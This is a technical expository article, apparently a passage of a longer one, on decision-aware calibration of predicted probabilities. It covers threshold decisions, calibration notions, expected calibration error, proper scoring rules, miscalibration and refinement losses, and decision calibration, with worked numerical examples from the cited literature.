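# Decision-aware calibration: judging predicted probabilities by the decisions they lead to

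## Predicted probabilities, decisions and the standard meaning of calibration

A probabilistic predictor assigns probabilities to possible outcomes instead of only naming one. A weather model gives the chance of rain, an image classifier the chance that a skin lesion is malignant, and a language model the chance that each option in a multiple-choice question is right. Such a predictor is calibrated when its probabilities match observed frequencies; for example, it rains on 60% of the days with a 60% forecast. Forecasters developed the idea, and machine learning researchers adopted it to test whether one can rely on a model's probabilities as stated.

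Decision-aware calibration is the study of how much someone loses by acting on predicted probabilities that don't match the true frequencies. Suppose the forecast is 40% on days when the true frequency of rain is 20%. A person who takes an umbrella only above 50% would leave it at home at either probability, so they lose nothing by the error. A person who takes it above 30% carries it on days when the true frequency is too low to justify it. Ordinary measures of calibration give the same error in both cases. Researchers have incorporated the losses from decisions into the measure of a predictor's error, the requirement that the predictor has to meet, and the objective for fitting a correction to its probabilities.

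### Acting on a probability

Let $X$ be the input and $Y$ the outcome, which falls into one of $C$ classes. We treat $Y$ as a list of $C$ numbers, with a 1 for the class that occurred and 0 for the rest, so that averaging many such lists gives the frequency of each class. For each input, the model returns an output distribution $\hat p(X)$, a list of $C$ probabilities that sum to 1. We write $q$ for a particular value of $\hat p(X)$.

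Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, describe a decision by a set of actions and a loss function. The task loss $\ell(y,a)$ is the cost of taking action $a$ when the outcome turns out to be $y$. The actions need not correspond to the classes: a doctor with probabilities for several skin diseases may be choosing between a biopsy and a second appointment. The best action under $q$, which statisticians call the Bayes act, is the one with the lowest expected loss:

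$$\delta_\ell(q) = \arg\min_a \sum_{j=1}^{C} q_j\,\ell(j,a).$$

The action with the best expected result is not always the one that suits the most probable outcome. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the example of a bank that must approve or refuse a credit card transaction. In Elkan's figures, refusing a fraudulent transaction gains the bank \$20 and refusing a legitimate one costs it \$20, while approving a fraudulent transaction loses the whole amount and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. For a \$1,000 transaction with a 5% chance of fraud, the expected result is −\$31 for approval and −\$18 for refusal, so the bank should refuse the transaction even though it is 95% likely to be legitimate.

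With two outcomes and two actions, the rule becomes a threshold. Let $p$ be the predicted probability that $Y=1$. Acting when $Y=0$ (a false positive) has loss $c$, failing to act when $Y=1$ (a false negative) has loss $1-c$, and correct decisions have no loss. The expected loss is $(1-p)c$ for acting and $p(1-c)$ for not acting, so acting is better exactly when $p > c$. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) gives the example of an umbrella, where the loss is 0.1 for carrying it on a dry day and 0.9 for not having it on a wet one. It is therefore worth carrying when the chance of rain is above 10%.

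Elkan shows that any two-by-two cost table in which errors cost more than correct decisions reduces to a single threshold, so this one-parameter family covers all such tables. Multiplying all costs by a positive number, or adding a constant to all of them, leaves the best action unchanged. If a false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs 5, then $c = 1/6$.

Elkan advised training a classifier on the data as they are and then using its probabilities to choose the best action, rather than rebalancing the training data to suit the costs. Users with different costs can then share one model. This approach depends heavily on the probabilities, which Elkan knew could be poor. Naive Bayes classifiers, a simple type popular at the time, tend to rank cases correctly but give probabilities too close to 0 or 1. For these, Elkan recommended finding by experiment which threshold on the model's score corresponds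 to the intended threshold.

### Three notions of calibration

The strictest requirement is distribution calibration, also known as canonical calibration. Among all inputs that receive the output distribution $q$, the outcomes must really follow $q$:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid \hat p(X) = q\,] = q \quad \text{for every } q.$$

A user who sees only the output of a calibrated predictor can do no better, on average, than to apply the best-action rule as though the predicted probabilities were true. But Gopalan and Hu point out that a disease predictor can be calibrated over the whole population and still be wrong for patients with a particular medical history, if there are few enough of them.

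Classwise calibration asks for less. It looks at one class at a time and ignores the rest of the list:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,Y_j \mid \hat p_j(X) = \beta\,] = \beta \quad \text{for every class } j \text{ and every } \beta.$$

Confidence calibration looks only at the class with the highest probability, and requires that this top answer be right as often as its probability indicates:

$$\Pr[\,Y = \arg\max \hat p(X) \mid \max \hat p(X) = \beta\,] = \beta.$$

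A predictor can pass both weaker tests and fail the strict one. Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating model calibration in classification*, constructed a three-class predictor with six equally frequent outputs. Each row below is one output, and each cell gives the predicted probability of a class, then its true frequency:

| First class | Second class | Third class |
|---|---|---|
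| 0.1 → 0.2 | 0.3 → 0.2 | 0.6 → 0.6 |
| 0.1 → 0 | 0.6 → 0.7 | 0.3 → 0.3 |
| 0.3 → 0.2 | 0.1 → 0.2 | 0.6 → 0.6 |
| 0.3 → 0.4 | 0.6 → 0.5 | 0.1 → 0.1 |
| 0.6 → 0.7 | 0.1 → 0 | 0.3 → 0.3 |
| 0.6 → 0.5 | 0.3 → 0.4 | 0.1 → 0.1 |

The top probability is always 0.6, and the top class is right 60% of the time on average over the six rows, so confidence calibration holds. Classwise calibration holds too. For example, the first class has a predicted probability of 0.1 in the first two rows, and its true frequencies there, 0.2 and 0, average to 0.1. But every row has at least one predicted probability that differs from the true frequency. Someone who takes a precaution against the first class whenever its predicted probability exceeds 0.15 would take none in the first two rows, although the class occurs 20% of the time in the first row.

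Vaicenavicius and colleagues imagine a self-driving car's camera that gives 90% to "no creature" and the remaining 10% to either "person" or "animal". Confidence calibration treats the two outputs as the same, but a careful driver would not. Classwise calibration can mislead a user who adds probabilities. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum, 2024) gives the example of a classifier whose probabilities for "cat" and for "dog" are each calibrated. The natural estimate for "cat or dog" is their sum, but this can be far off because the model may understate both on the same pictures.

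### The ideal map and the expected calibration error

Miscalibration is in principle repairable without touching the model. For each output distribution $q$, collect all the inputs that receive it and record how often each class occurs among them:

$$f^*(q) = \mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid \hat p(X) = q\,].$$

This function, $f^*$, is the ideal map. Vaicenavicius and colleagues call it the canonical calibration function. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) also uses the name "true calibration map" and notes that it is unknown in practice. A predictor is distribution calibrated exactly when $f^*$ leaves every output unchanged. In *Task-Aware Calibration*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2026) use the same function as the target for correcting a language model's distributions over its possible answers.

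A two-output predictor from *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) illustrates the definition. On half of the days the forecast for rain is 0.4, and it rains on 20% of those days. On the other half the forecast is 0.6, and it rains on 80%. The ideal map sends 0.4 to 0.2 and 0.6 to 0.8. Anyone with a long enough record of forecasts and weather can work out this map and interpret the forecasts accordingly.

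The usual summary of such gaps is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average absolute difference between the stated probability and the observed frequency. For a yes-or-no outcome it is

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \mathbb{E}\,\big|\,f^*(\hat p(X)) - \hat p(X)\,\big|.$$

In the example both gaps are 0.2, so the ECE is 0.2. Real models rarely give exactly the same probability twice, and the standard estimate therefore sorts the predictions into bins. In the version of Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, which concerns the top answer only, $B_m$ is the set of predictions whose top probability falls into the $m$-th of $M$ equal intervals, and

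$$\widehat{\mathrm{ECE}} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\,\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\,\big|,$$

where $n$ is the number of predictions, acc is the share of correct answers in the bin and conf the average top probability. Theorists often use the same name for the error of the whole output distribution, which is a far more demanding quantity.

A predictor can have a low ECE without being useful. In the same climate as before, a forecast of 0.5 every day has an ECE of zero, because it rains on half of all days. That is a lower ECE than the two-output predictor's, even though the constant forecast contains none of that predictor's information about which days are wet. Vaicenavicius and colleagues prove more generally that, for any function of the input, however crude, a predictor that reports the outcome frequencies given the function's value is calibrated.

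The measure is also unstable. Suppose the constant forecast is changed to 0.501 on days that turn out dry and 0.499 on days that turn out wet. Someone planning a picnic would not notice the difference, but the exact ECE jumps from 0 to 0.501. The estimate with ten bins also jumps, because a bin edge at 0.5 separates the two values, but with fifteen bins they share a bin and the estimate stays at 0. *Calibration tests in multi-class classification* (2019) argues that the common calibration measures also lack a meaningful unit or scale. An ECE of 0.2 is a gap between probabilities, which cannot by itself be converted into money, missed diagnoses or wet clothes.

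### Proper scoring rules

An older way to grade probabilities does have a direct link to decisions. A scoring rule $S(q,y)$ assigns a penalty to the forecast $q$ once the outcome $y$ is known. It is proper if a forecaster who believes in the distribution $r$ can never lower the expected penalty by reporting something else:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim r}\,S(r,y) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim r}\,S(q,y) \quad \text{for all } q \text{ and } r.$$

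Squared error is proper, and so is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true outcome, which is the usual training objective for classifiers. Absolute error is not proper, because it rewards exaggeration. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70% expects an absolute error of 0.42 from reporting 0.7 but only 0.30 from reporting 1.

Hu and Wu give a short proof that every decision task induces a proper scoring rule. The user takes the best action under the forecast $q$, and the penalty is the resulting loss, $S_\ell(q,y) = \ell(y,\delta_\ell(q))$. If outcomes follow $r$, the action with the lowest expected loss is $\delta_\ell(r)$, so no forecast has a lower expected penalty than $r$. Conversely, every proper scoring rule is induced by some decision task, because the choice of a forecast can itself be treated as the action. In the threshold task above, a forecast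 above $c$ incurs a penalty of $c$ if the event doesn't happen, and a forecast below $c$ incurs $1-c$ if it does. All forecasts on the same side of the threshold therefore score the same.

Different scoring rules can rank the same two models in different orders. Since each task has its own rule, two users with different tasks can disagree about which model is better and both be right.

### Why practice settled on the top answer

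Distribution calibration would serve all these users, but it is very hard to check when there are many classes. Rounding each probability to a multiple of one tenth leaves 11 possible output distributions for two classes, 66 for three and 92,378 for ten. Guo and colleagues had only 5,000 images for fitting corrections on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, so most of the 92,378 distributions would not be predicted for any image.

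Cleverer statistics cannot remove the obstacle. Gopalan and colleagues prove that any test which reliably separates perfectly calibrated predictors from those at least a distance $\alpha$ away from calibration needs a number of samples

$$n \ge (b/\alpha)^{(C-1)/2}$$

for some constant $b$, once $C$ is large enough. Their argument compares two worlds in which a predictor uses a huge collection of well-separated output distributions, all equally often. In one world each outcome is a fresh draw from the stated distribution, and the predictor is perfectly calibrated. In the other, each distribution has a single label, drawn once in advance, that occurs every time the distribution appears. That predictor is badly miscalibrated, since it reports uncertainty where there is none. The two worlds look identical until some output distribution turns up twice, and among $N$ equally likely distributions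 this takes on the order of $\sqrt{N}$ samples. The size of the collection grows exponentially with the number of classes, and its square root does too.

A weaker error measure avoids the barrier. Bairaktari and Nguyen (2025), in *Sample-efficient Multiclass Calibration under $\ell_p$ Error*, study a family of error measures with a parameter $p \ge 1$ (not a probability here). Each measure multiplies every bin's gap by the share of cases in the bin, raises these products to the power $p$, adds them and takes the $p$-th root. ECE for the whole distribution is the case $p=1$. For every $p>1$, they give an algorithm that recalibrates a model with a number of samples polynomial in the number of classes. However, errors spread over many small bins then add little to the total. For example, if a predictor has 10,000 equally common outputs and its probability for one class is off by 0.2 in all of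 them, that class contributes an error of 0.2 at $p=1$ but only 0.002 at $p=2$.

Practitioners instead checked only the top answer, which leaves one number per input however many classes there are. The paper by Guo and colleagues did much to establish this practice. They found that the image classifiers of the time were more accurate than older networks but far too confident, and that temperature scaling removed most of the calibration error. Temperature scaling adjusts a single number that makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme together. For ResNet-110, a 110-layer network, on the hundred classes of CIFAR-100, it reduced the ECE with 15 bins from 16.53% to 1.26%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) still presents temperature scaling as the simplest and most effective method of its kind, and ECE as the measure to use with it.

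Temperature scaling never changes which class is most probable, so it cannot reduce accuracy, and a user who always picks that class makes the same choices before and after the correction. The fall from 16.53% to 1.26% can matter only to users whose best action depends on how large the probabilities are.

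## The loss that miscalibration causes in one decision

Take a user with a known task loss $\ell$ who receives the output distribution $q$. If they trust it, they choose the best action under $q$. If they know the ideal map, they choose the best action under $f^*(q)$ instead. Outcomes among the inputs that receive $q$ follow $f^*(q)$, so this distribution determines what either choice costs on average. The price of trusting $q$ is the difference:

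$$D_\ell(q,r)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim r}\,\ell(y,\delta_\ell(q))-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim r}\,\ell(y,\delta_\ell(r)),\qquad r=f^*(q).$$

The decision loss of miscalibration is the average of this difference over all inputs, $\mathbb{E}[D_\ell(\hat p(X),f^*(\hat p(X)))]$. Hu and Wu introduced it for yes-or-no outcomes and called it calibration fixed decision loss. Tomov and colleagues apply the same formula to a language model's distribution over its possible answers and call the result task calibration error (TCE).

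Gopalan and Hu's definition compares the trusting user with one who may use any rule to turn forecasts into actions. It is equivalent to the definition used here, because any such rule has to pick one action for all the inputs that share the output $q$, and the best single action for them is the best action under $f^*(q)$. The decision loss is therefore the most a user could gain by reinterpreting the forecasts. It excludes any gain from information that the forecasts don't contain.

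### The divergence that belongs to a task

The same quantity follows from the scoring rule that the task induces, $S_\ell(q,y)=\ell(y,\delta_\ell(q))$. Every scoring rule has a divergence, which is the extra expected penalty for forecasting $q$ when outcomes follow $r$:

$$D_S(q,r)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim r}\,S(q,y)-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim r}\,S(r,y).$$

For a proper rule the divergence is never negative. For squared error, it is the squared distance between $q$ and $r$. For the negative logarithm, it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Putting $S_\ell$ into the formula gives the $D_\ell$ defined above. The decision loss of miscalibration is thus an average distance between forecasts and frequencies, like the ECE, but the task determines how to measure the distance. It is in the units of the task loss, such as dollars or missed diagnoses.

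Some tasks penalise every error in the forecast. Suppose the action is a number $a$ between 0 and 1 and the loss is $(a-y)^2$. The best action is then to report the probability, and the decision loss is the average squared gap between forecast and frequency. This loss is 0.04 for the predictor that forecasts 0.4 when the frequency is 0.2 and 0.6 when the frequency is 0.8.

However, Hu and Wu prove that no task has the ECE as its decision loss. Once a forecast $q$ has fixed the action, the expected loss is a straight line in the true frequency $r$, and $D_\ell$ is the height of that line above the lowest expected loss attainable at $r$. For this height to equal $|q-r|$, the curve of lowest losses would need a corner at $q$ and be straight everywhere else. The curve is the same for every $q$, so it can't have that shape for all of them.

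### One predictor at every threshold

In the threshold task, a needless action incurs a loss of $c$ and a missed one incurs a loss of $1-c$. When the event has frequency $r$, the expected losses of acting and not acting differ by $|r-c|$. A forecast on the same side of $c$ as $r$ therefore adds nothing to the expected loss, while a forecast on the wrong side adds $|r-c|$.

Consider the 0.4/0.6 predictor and a person who takes an umbrella above $c=0.3$. When the forecast is 0.4 they take it, at an expected loss of $0.8\times0.3=0.24$. Leaving it at home would have cost $0.2\times0.7=0.14$. They lose 0.1 on these days and nothing on the others, which makes 0.05 on average. The same calculation for every threshold gives:

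| Threshold $c$ | Choice at forecast 0.4 | Choice at forecast 0.6 | Decision loss | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.2 | act, rightly | act, rightly | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | act, wrongly | act, rightly | $(c-0.2)/2$ | 0.2 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | don't act, rightly | act, rightly | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | don't act, rightly | don't act, wrongly | $(0.8-c)/2$ | 0.2 |
| above 0.8 | don't act, rightly | don't act, rightly | 0 | 0.2 |

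The loss is greatest, at almost 0.1, for thresholds just below 0.4 or just above 0.6. For thresholds near 0.2 or 0.8, the user still makes the wrong choice but loses little, because the two actions have nearly the same expected loss at the true frequency. Miscalibration causes a loss only when the threshold falls between the forecast and the true frequency, and the size of that loss depends on how far the frequency is from the threshold, not from the forecast.

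Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, prove the general version for two outcomes and two actions. The loss from a wrong decision is $|r-c|$ times a sum, which adds up how much worse each of the two kinds of error is than the right decision. In Elkan's example of a \$1,000 card transaction, refusing a legitimate payment is \$40 worse than approving it, and approving a fraudulent one is \$1,020 worse than refusing it. The sum is \$1,060, so the bank should refuse when the chance of fraud exceeds 40/1,060, or about 3.8%. If the model predicts 3% for transactions of which 5% are fraudulent, the bank approves them and loses \$13 on each compared with refusing. If the model predicts 20% for the same transactions, the error is more than seven times as large, but the bank loses nothing because it would also refuse them at the correct 5%.

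With more outcomes and actions, the set of all output distributions divides into regions, one for each best action. An error causes a loss only if it moves the prediction into the region of an action that is worse under the true frequencies. The regions get smaller as the number of actions grows. In the quadratic task, every forecast has its own best action, so every error causes a loss.

The usual summaries can also miss errors that do cross a decision boundary. For a user who picks the top class, the three-class predictor from Vaicenavicius and colleagues has a decision loss of zero, since the top class is the right choice at all six outputs. But the user who takes a precaution when the predicted probability of the first class is above 0.15 wrongly takes none at one of the six. The resulting loss is 0.05 on a sixth of the inputs, or about 0.008 on average, even though the ECE for the top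 class is zero.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues show that if the true frequency never falls as the forecast rises, a user can remove the loss by moving the decision threshold, which works as well as recalibrating the probabilities. The person with $c=0.3$ can take the umbrella when the forecast is above 0.5 instead of 0.3. Finding the new threshold takes as much effort as recalibrating because it requires the same record of forecasts and outcomes. Moving the threshold also fails when the frequencies are out of order. If forecasts of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 correspond to frequencies of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4, a user with $c=0.5$ should act only when the forecast is 0.5, but any threshold low enough to include 0.5 also includes 0.7.

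The same paper compares these quantities on real classifiers, using six pretrained models for detecting hate speech, 14 datasets and 11 thresholds between 0.01 and 0.99. For each combination, the researchers estimated the decision loss and then recalibrated the model by isotonic regression, which fits a never-decreasing curve from forecasts to frequencies. The estimate closely tracked the improvement in decisions, with a squared correlation of 0.88. This is reassuring but not surprising, because the estimate measures nearly the same quantity as the improvement. More tellingly, the ECE and three other calibration errors correlated very poorly with the improvement, for this and four other recalibration methods.

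### What no recalibration can repair

A user who acts on perfectly recalibrated probabilities can still do worse than one who knows the true chance in each case. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives the example of a cancer-risk classifier that assigns 0.6 to a group of patients, 60% of whom have cancer. The group may include some patients who all have cancer and others of whom only 20% do. The forecast of 0.6 is then calibrated, but it is wrong for every patient in the group.

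Let $p^*(X)$ be the distribution of outcomes given everything in the input. The total excess loss is the loss of acting on $\hat p(X)$ minus the loss of acting on $p^*(X)$. To split it, insert a user who acts on $f^*(\hat p(X))$ between the two:

$$\mathbb{E}\,D_\ell(\hat p,p^*)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,D_\ell(\hat p,f^*(\hat p))}_{\text{decision loss of miscalibration}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,D_\ell(f^*(\hat p),p^*)}_{\text{refinement loss}}.$$

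The left side and the last term compare each action with the best one for the individual input. Computing the decision loss of miscalibration requires only the frequencies $f^*(q)$, because each of the two users it compares treats all inputs with the output $q$ alike, so their losses depend only on how often each outcome occurs among those inputs. Neither term can be negative.

Forecasters already knew how to separate a forecast's reliability from its power to tell cases apart under squared error. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, extended this split to proper scores for any finite number of outcomes. The version above comes from Kull and Flach (2015), in *Novel Decompositions of Proper Scoring Rules for Classification*. They state it for strictly proper rules, under which only the true distribution attains the lowest expected penalty.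 The threshold task doesn't meet that condition, since it penalises all forecasts on one side of $c$ equally, but the lemma behind their theorem needs only a proper rule. Kull and Flach use "grouping loss" for what Tomov and colleagues call refinement loss. Their own "refinement loss" also includes the irreducible loss that remains even for someone who knows $p^*$.

Kull and Flach illustrate the split with eight cases. Their model gives a probability of 0.9 to the first four, of which three are positive, and 0.3 to the last four, of which two are positive. The ideal map changes these values to 0.75 and 0.5. The true probabilities are 1 for the first two cases and 0.5 for the other six, a difference that depends on a feature the model doesn't use. Under squared error, summed over both classes, miscalibration and refinement each contribute 0.0625 to a total of 0.5, and the remaining 0.375 is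 irreducible. In threshold tasks the same model gives a different split each time:

| Threshold $c$ | Decision loss of miscalibration | Refinement loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.025 |
| 0.8 | 0.025 | 0.05 |

At $c=0.4$ the user should act in all eight cases. With the raw forecast of 0.3, they wrongly fail to act in four of them, and recalibration fixes this completely. At $c=0.6$ they should act only in the first two cases. Recalibration changes none of their actions. It lowers 0.9 to 0.75, which is still above the threshold, so they still act in the third and fourth cases too. A recalibration map can't help here because its input is 0.9 in all four cases, so it must return the same value for each.

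The constant forecast of 0.5, calibrated but useless, has only refinement loss. Suppose the most anyone can know about a day is whether its chance of rain is 20% or 80%. At $c=0.3$, someone who follows the constant forecast always takes the umbrella and loses 0.05 on average, the same as someone who follows the 0.4/0.6 predictor. Recalibration removes all of the loss for the 0.4/0.6 predictor but none of it for the constant forecast.

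Differences within a group matter only if they straddle the threshold. If half of the patients in the cancer example have a 100% risk and half a 20% risk, a doctor who treats above 10% should treat them all, and nothing is lost by giving them the same forecast. A doctor who treats above 50% treats the lower-risk half needlessly, at an average loss of $(0.5-0.2)/2=0.15$. In their 2025 paper, Perez-Lebel and colleagues bound this loss for a group with outcome frequency $m$ in which the true probabilities have variance $V$. With costs of $c$ and $1-c$, it lies between

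$$\max\{0,\;V-V_{\min}\}\quad\text{and}\quad\tfrac12\Big(\sqrt{V+(m-c)^2}-|m-c|\Big).$$

Here $V_{\min}$ is the largest variance the group can have with every patient on the same side of the threshold. It equals $(1-m)(m-c)$ if $m\ge c$, and $m(c-m)$ otherwise. In the cancer example $V=0.16$, and at $c=0.5$ the bounds are 0.12 and about 0.156, while the true value is 0.15. When $m$ equals the threshold, $V_{\min}$ is zero and any variation within the group causes some loss. Recalibration is therefore least adequate where the corrected probabilities are close to the decision threshold.

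In the hate-speech experiments, the sum of the two estimated losses predicted the gain from fine-tuning the models' last layer, with a squared correlation of 0.83. The squared correlation was 0.6 for the miscalibration estimate alone and at most 0.2 for the ECE, squared error and other common metrics. More elaborate recalibration methods did no better than isotonic regression. Fine-tuning gained more, as did stacking, which trains a further model on the inputs together with the original predictions. However, stacked boosted trees took about ten million times as much computing time as isotonic regression. Estimating both losses first can show whether the extra computing time is worthwhile. If refinement loss is small for the task, quick recalibration captures most of the possible gain.

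### Measure, requirement and fitting objective

A user always applies a task loss when choosing an action. Methods described as decision-aware can also use the loss at three earlier points, and they differ in which points they use.

Calibration can take decisions into account through the error measure, as in the decision loss of miscalibration, or through the requirement that a predictor has to meet. A predictor can have no error on such a measure and still fail such a requirement. At $c=0.5$ the 0.4/0.6 predictor has a decision loss of zero, so its user chooses well, but they would budget badly because it leads them to expect a loss of 0.2 a day when they incur 0.1. The difference between the expected and actual loss is the loss gap. Decision calibration, the requirement from Zhao and colleagues, rules out such gaps for every loss and decision rule in a chosen set. The predictor would fail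 it for any set that includes this task's loss and the best-action rule.

The loss can also be part of the objective used to fit a model or a correction. Perez-Lebel and colleagues mention decision trees that choose their splits by cost, and training losses with misclassification costs built in. A model fitted this way may need retraining when the costs change. The loss from a threshold decision is also hard to minimize, because it stays constant until some case crosses the threshold. As Kull and Flach point out for error rates, a search by small improvements then gets little guidance, and smooth substitutes such as squared error work better.

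Tomov and colleagues use the task loss in their measure and in choosing an answer, but not in their calibration target or in fitting the recalibration map. Their target is distribution calibration, which is defined without any loss, and they fit the map by minimising the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the true answer.

### If the costs change

One objection to the decision loss is that it can be zero even when the probabilities are wrong. The 0.4/0.6 predictor is wrong every day, but a user with $c=0.41$ would never find out from their losses. A small change in $c$ can also change the loss sharply. If the umbrella becomes slightly less of a nuisance and $c$ drops to 0.39, the decision loss jumps from 0 to 0.095. The ECE is 0.2 in both cases, so the user could have used it to detect the miscalibration before $c$ changed.

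This objection doesn't count against the measure's intended use, which is for a known task. It measures whether a user with given costs would gain from recalibration, and at $c=0.41$ this user would not. If the costs change, the user can recompute it from the same forecasts and outcomes. The objection does hold when someone treats a low value as proof that the probabilities themselves are calibrated, for instance when passing the forecasts on to people with other costs. Gopalan and Hu prove that only a perfectly calibrated predictor has zero decision loss in every task.

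Many users are between these two positions. They know their threshold roughly, so they can compute the loss over the range of plausible values. In this example, the predictor's errors are harmless if $c$ lies between 0.45 and 0.55, but a user who can only say that $c$ lies between 0.3 and 0.5 may lose up to 0.1. A user who considers every threshold from 0 to 1 equally likely can take the average loss, which is 0.02 here and always equals half the mean squared gap between forecast and frequency. For users who know nothing about the task, Hu and Wu propose the worst-case loss over all tasks with bounded payoffs.

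## Calibration for a chosen set of decisions

A company that sells a skin-disease classifier to several hospitals doesn't know how they will act on its probabilities. The hospitals have different treatments available, and their losses may change when a new treatment arrives. Distribution calibration would protect all of them, but the company would need far too many images to verify it. Zhao and colleagues proposed a narrower guarantee called decision calibration. The company names a set of losses, and any hospital whose loss is in the set can act on the probabilities as stated. The hospital also learns how much loss to expect, which it may be unable to work out afterwards if it can't follow up on all its patients.

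### What decision calibration requires

Let $\mathcal L$ be a set of losses and $\mathcal D$ a set of decision rules, each of which maps an output distribution to an action. Write $A=\delta(\hat p(X))$ for the action that a rule $\delta$ chooses. The predictor is decision calibrated for $\mathcal L$ and $\mathcal D$ if

$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{j=1}^{C}\hat p_j(X)\,\ell(j,A)\Big]=\mathbb E\big[\ell(Y,A)\big]$$

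for every loss $\ell$ in $\mathcal L$ and every rule $\delta$ in $\mathcal D$ with the same actions. The left side is the loss that users expect if they believe the predictions, and they can compute it without seeing any outcomes. The right side is the loss they incur, so the loss gap must be zero.

Zhao and colleagues usually name only the losses, and let $\mathcal D$ contain the best-action rule of each. The equation must then hold for every combination, including one user's loss with another user's rule. A user with a loss $\ell$ in the set who follows their own rule $\delta_\ell$ therefore incurs, on average, the loss they expect. They also would not do better by following the rule $\delta_{\ell'}$ of another loss in the set, a property Zhao and colleagues call "no regret". If outcomes followed the predictions, $\delta_\ell$ would have the lower loss, because it picks the best action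 for every output. Expected and incurred loss agree on average for both rules, so $\delta_\ell$ has the lower incurred loss too.

### Wrong expectations and wrong actions

A loss gap can occur even when the user acts correctly. With the 0.4/0.6 predictor, a user with a threshold of 0.5 always makes the better choice but expects too large a loss. For example, a user with 0–1 loss says whether it will rain and loses 1 if they are wrong. They expect to lose 0.4 on average but lose only 0.2.

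A predictor can also have no loss gap and still lead the user to the wrong decision. Suppose one gives a 0.6 probability of rain on half of the days, when the true frequency is 0.4, and 0.2 on the other half, when it never rains. At 0.6 the user predicts rain, expects a loss of 0.4 and incurs 0.6. At 0.2 they predict no rain, expect a loss of 0.2 and incur none. Expected and incurred loss both average 0.3, so there is no loss gap. But predicting no rain at 0.6 would have reduced their loss on those days from 0.6 to 0.4, so trusting the forecast raises their average loss by 0.1.

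This predictor passes the test if the set contains only 0–1 loss, but fails if the set also includes the loss of someone with a threshold of 0.7, whose rule never predicts rain for these forecasts. Under that rule, the expected 0–1 loss is the average forecast, 0.4, while the incurred loss is the average frequency, 0.2. Never predicting rain is also better for a user with 0–1 loss than following their own rule, which incurs 0.3. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in general terms in *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions*. Checking each loss only under its own best-action rule is a weaker requirement than checking it under the rules of all the losses.

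### Which users the older notions protect

Zhao and colleagues prove that confidence, classwise and distribution calibration are each equivalent to decision calibration for a particular family of losses. For confidence calibration, the user either names a class or says "I don't know". The loss is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right one and $\beta$ for abstaining. The best action is to name the top class if its probability exceeds $1-\beta$ and otherwise abstain. The loss from abstaining is the same whatever the outcome, so only the named answers contribute to the loss gap. The gap is zero for every $\beta$ exactly when, for every cutoff, the average top probability above it equals the share of correct answers. This condition is equivalent to confidence calibration, because subtracting the totals above one cutoff from those above a lower one gives the same equality for the predictions in between.

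For classwise calibration, each user in the family answers yes, no or "I don't know" to a question about a single class. Abstaining has a loss of 1, and each kind of error has its own loss. No user in this family asks about "cat or dog", so classwise calibration can fail a user who does. Distribution calibration corresponds to the family of all losses. This family includes users who report a whole distribution and whose loss is the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to the true outcome. Their best action is to report $q$ itself, so they respond differently to every output.

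Even users whose losses are in the family can lose by trusting the predictor. The three-class predictor of Vaicenavicius and colleagues is classwise calibrated, so a user who takes a precaution when the first class has a probability above 0.15 has no loss gap and could not gain by choosing another threshold for that probability. But their decision loss of miscalibration is about 0.008, because the probabilities of the other two classes show when a predicted 0.1 corresponds to a true frequency of 0.2. A "no regret" guarantee covers only the rules in the set, whereas the decision loss compares the user's rule with every possible reinterpretation of the output.

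Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, give a different reason to trust a decision-calibrated predictor. They consider a cautious user who knows only that the predictor is decision-calibrated for the user's loss, and who wants the best result in the worst case consistent with that knowledge. Decision calibration guarantees that the best-action rule has the same average loss in every consistent case. In one of those cases the predictions are exactly right, and there no other rule does better. So no other rule can have a better worst case.

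Suppose a predictor gives a 0.6 chance of rain on half the days and 0.8 on the other half, and it rains on 40% of the first group and all of the second. A user with 0–1 loss predicts rain every day, and the average forecast matches the average frequency of rain, 0.7. If the user knows only that these averages match, they can't tell whether the frequency of rain at a forecast of 0.6 is 0.4 or 0.8, so it is reasonable to take the forecast at face value. With a record of outcomes for each forecast, they would predict no rain at 0.6 and reduce their average loss by 0.1. The result of Kiyani and colleagues therefore justifies trusting the forecasts when the user has no such record.

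Kiyani and colleagues also derive the best cautious rule for weaker guarantees. It takes the best action under the least favourable distribution that the guarantee allows. They tested one such rule on two regression datasets, using a weak form of calibration that training on squared error provides automatically. The cautious rule did better than simply trusting the predictions when the data changed in ways that preserved this weak calibration, and only slightly worse when the data didn't change.

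### Why a limit on the number of actions helps

A company can't list every loss its customers might have, but it may know that none of them chooses among more than, say, five actions. Zhao and colleagues therefore consider the set of all losses with $K$ actions. This set is infinite, but it has a simple structure. A decision rule sorts the inputs into $K$ groups, one for each action. Within a group the action is fixed, so the loss gap depends only on the average difference between predictions and outcomes. Multiplying a loss by ten multiplies its gap by ten, so they limit the size of the losses: the squared costs of each action, summed over the outcomes, may add up to at most 1. The largest gap that any such loss can have under the rule $\delta$ is then

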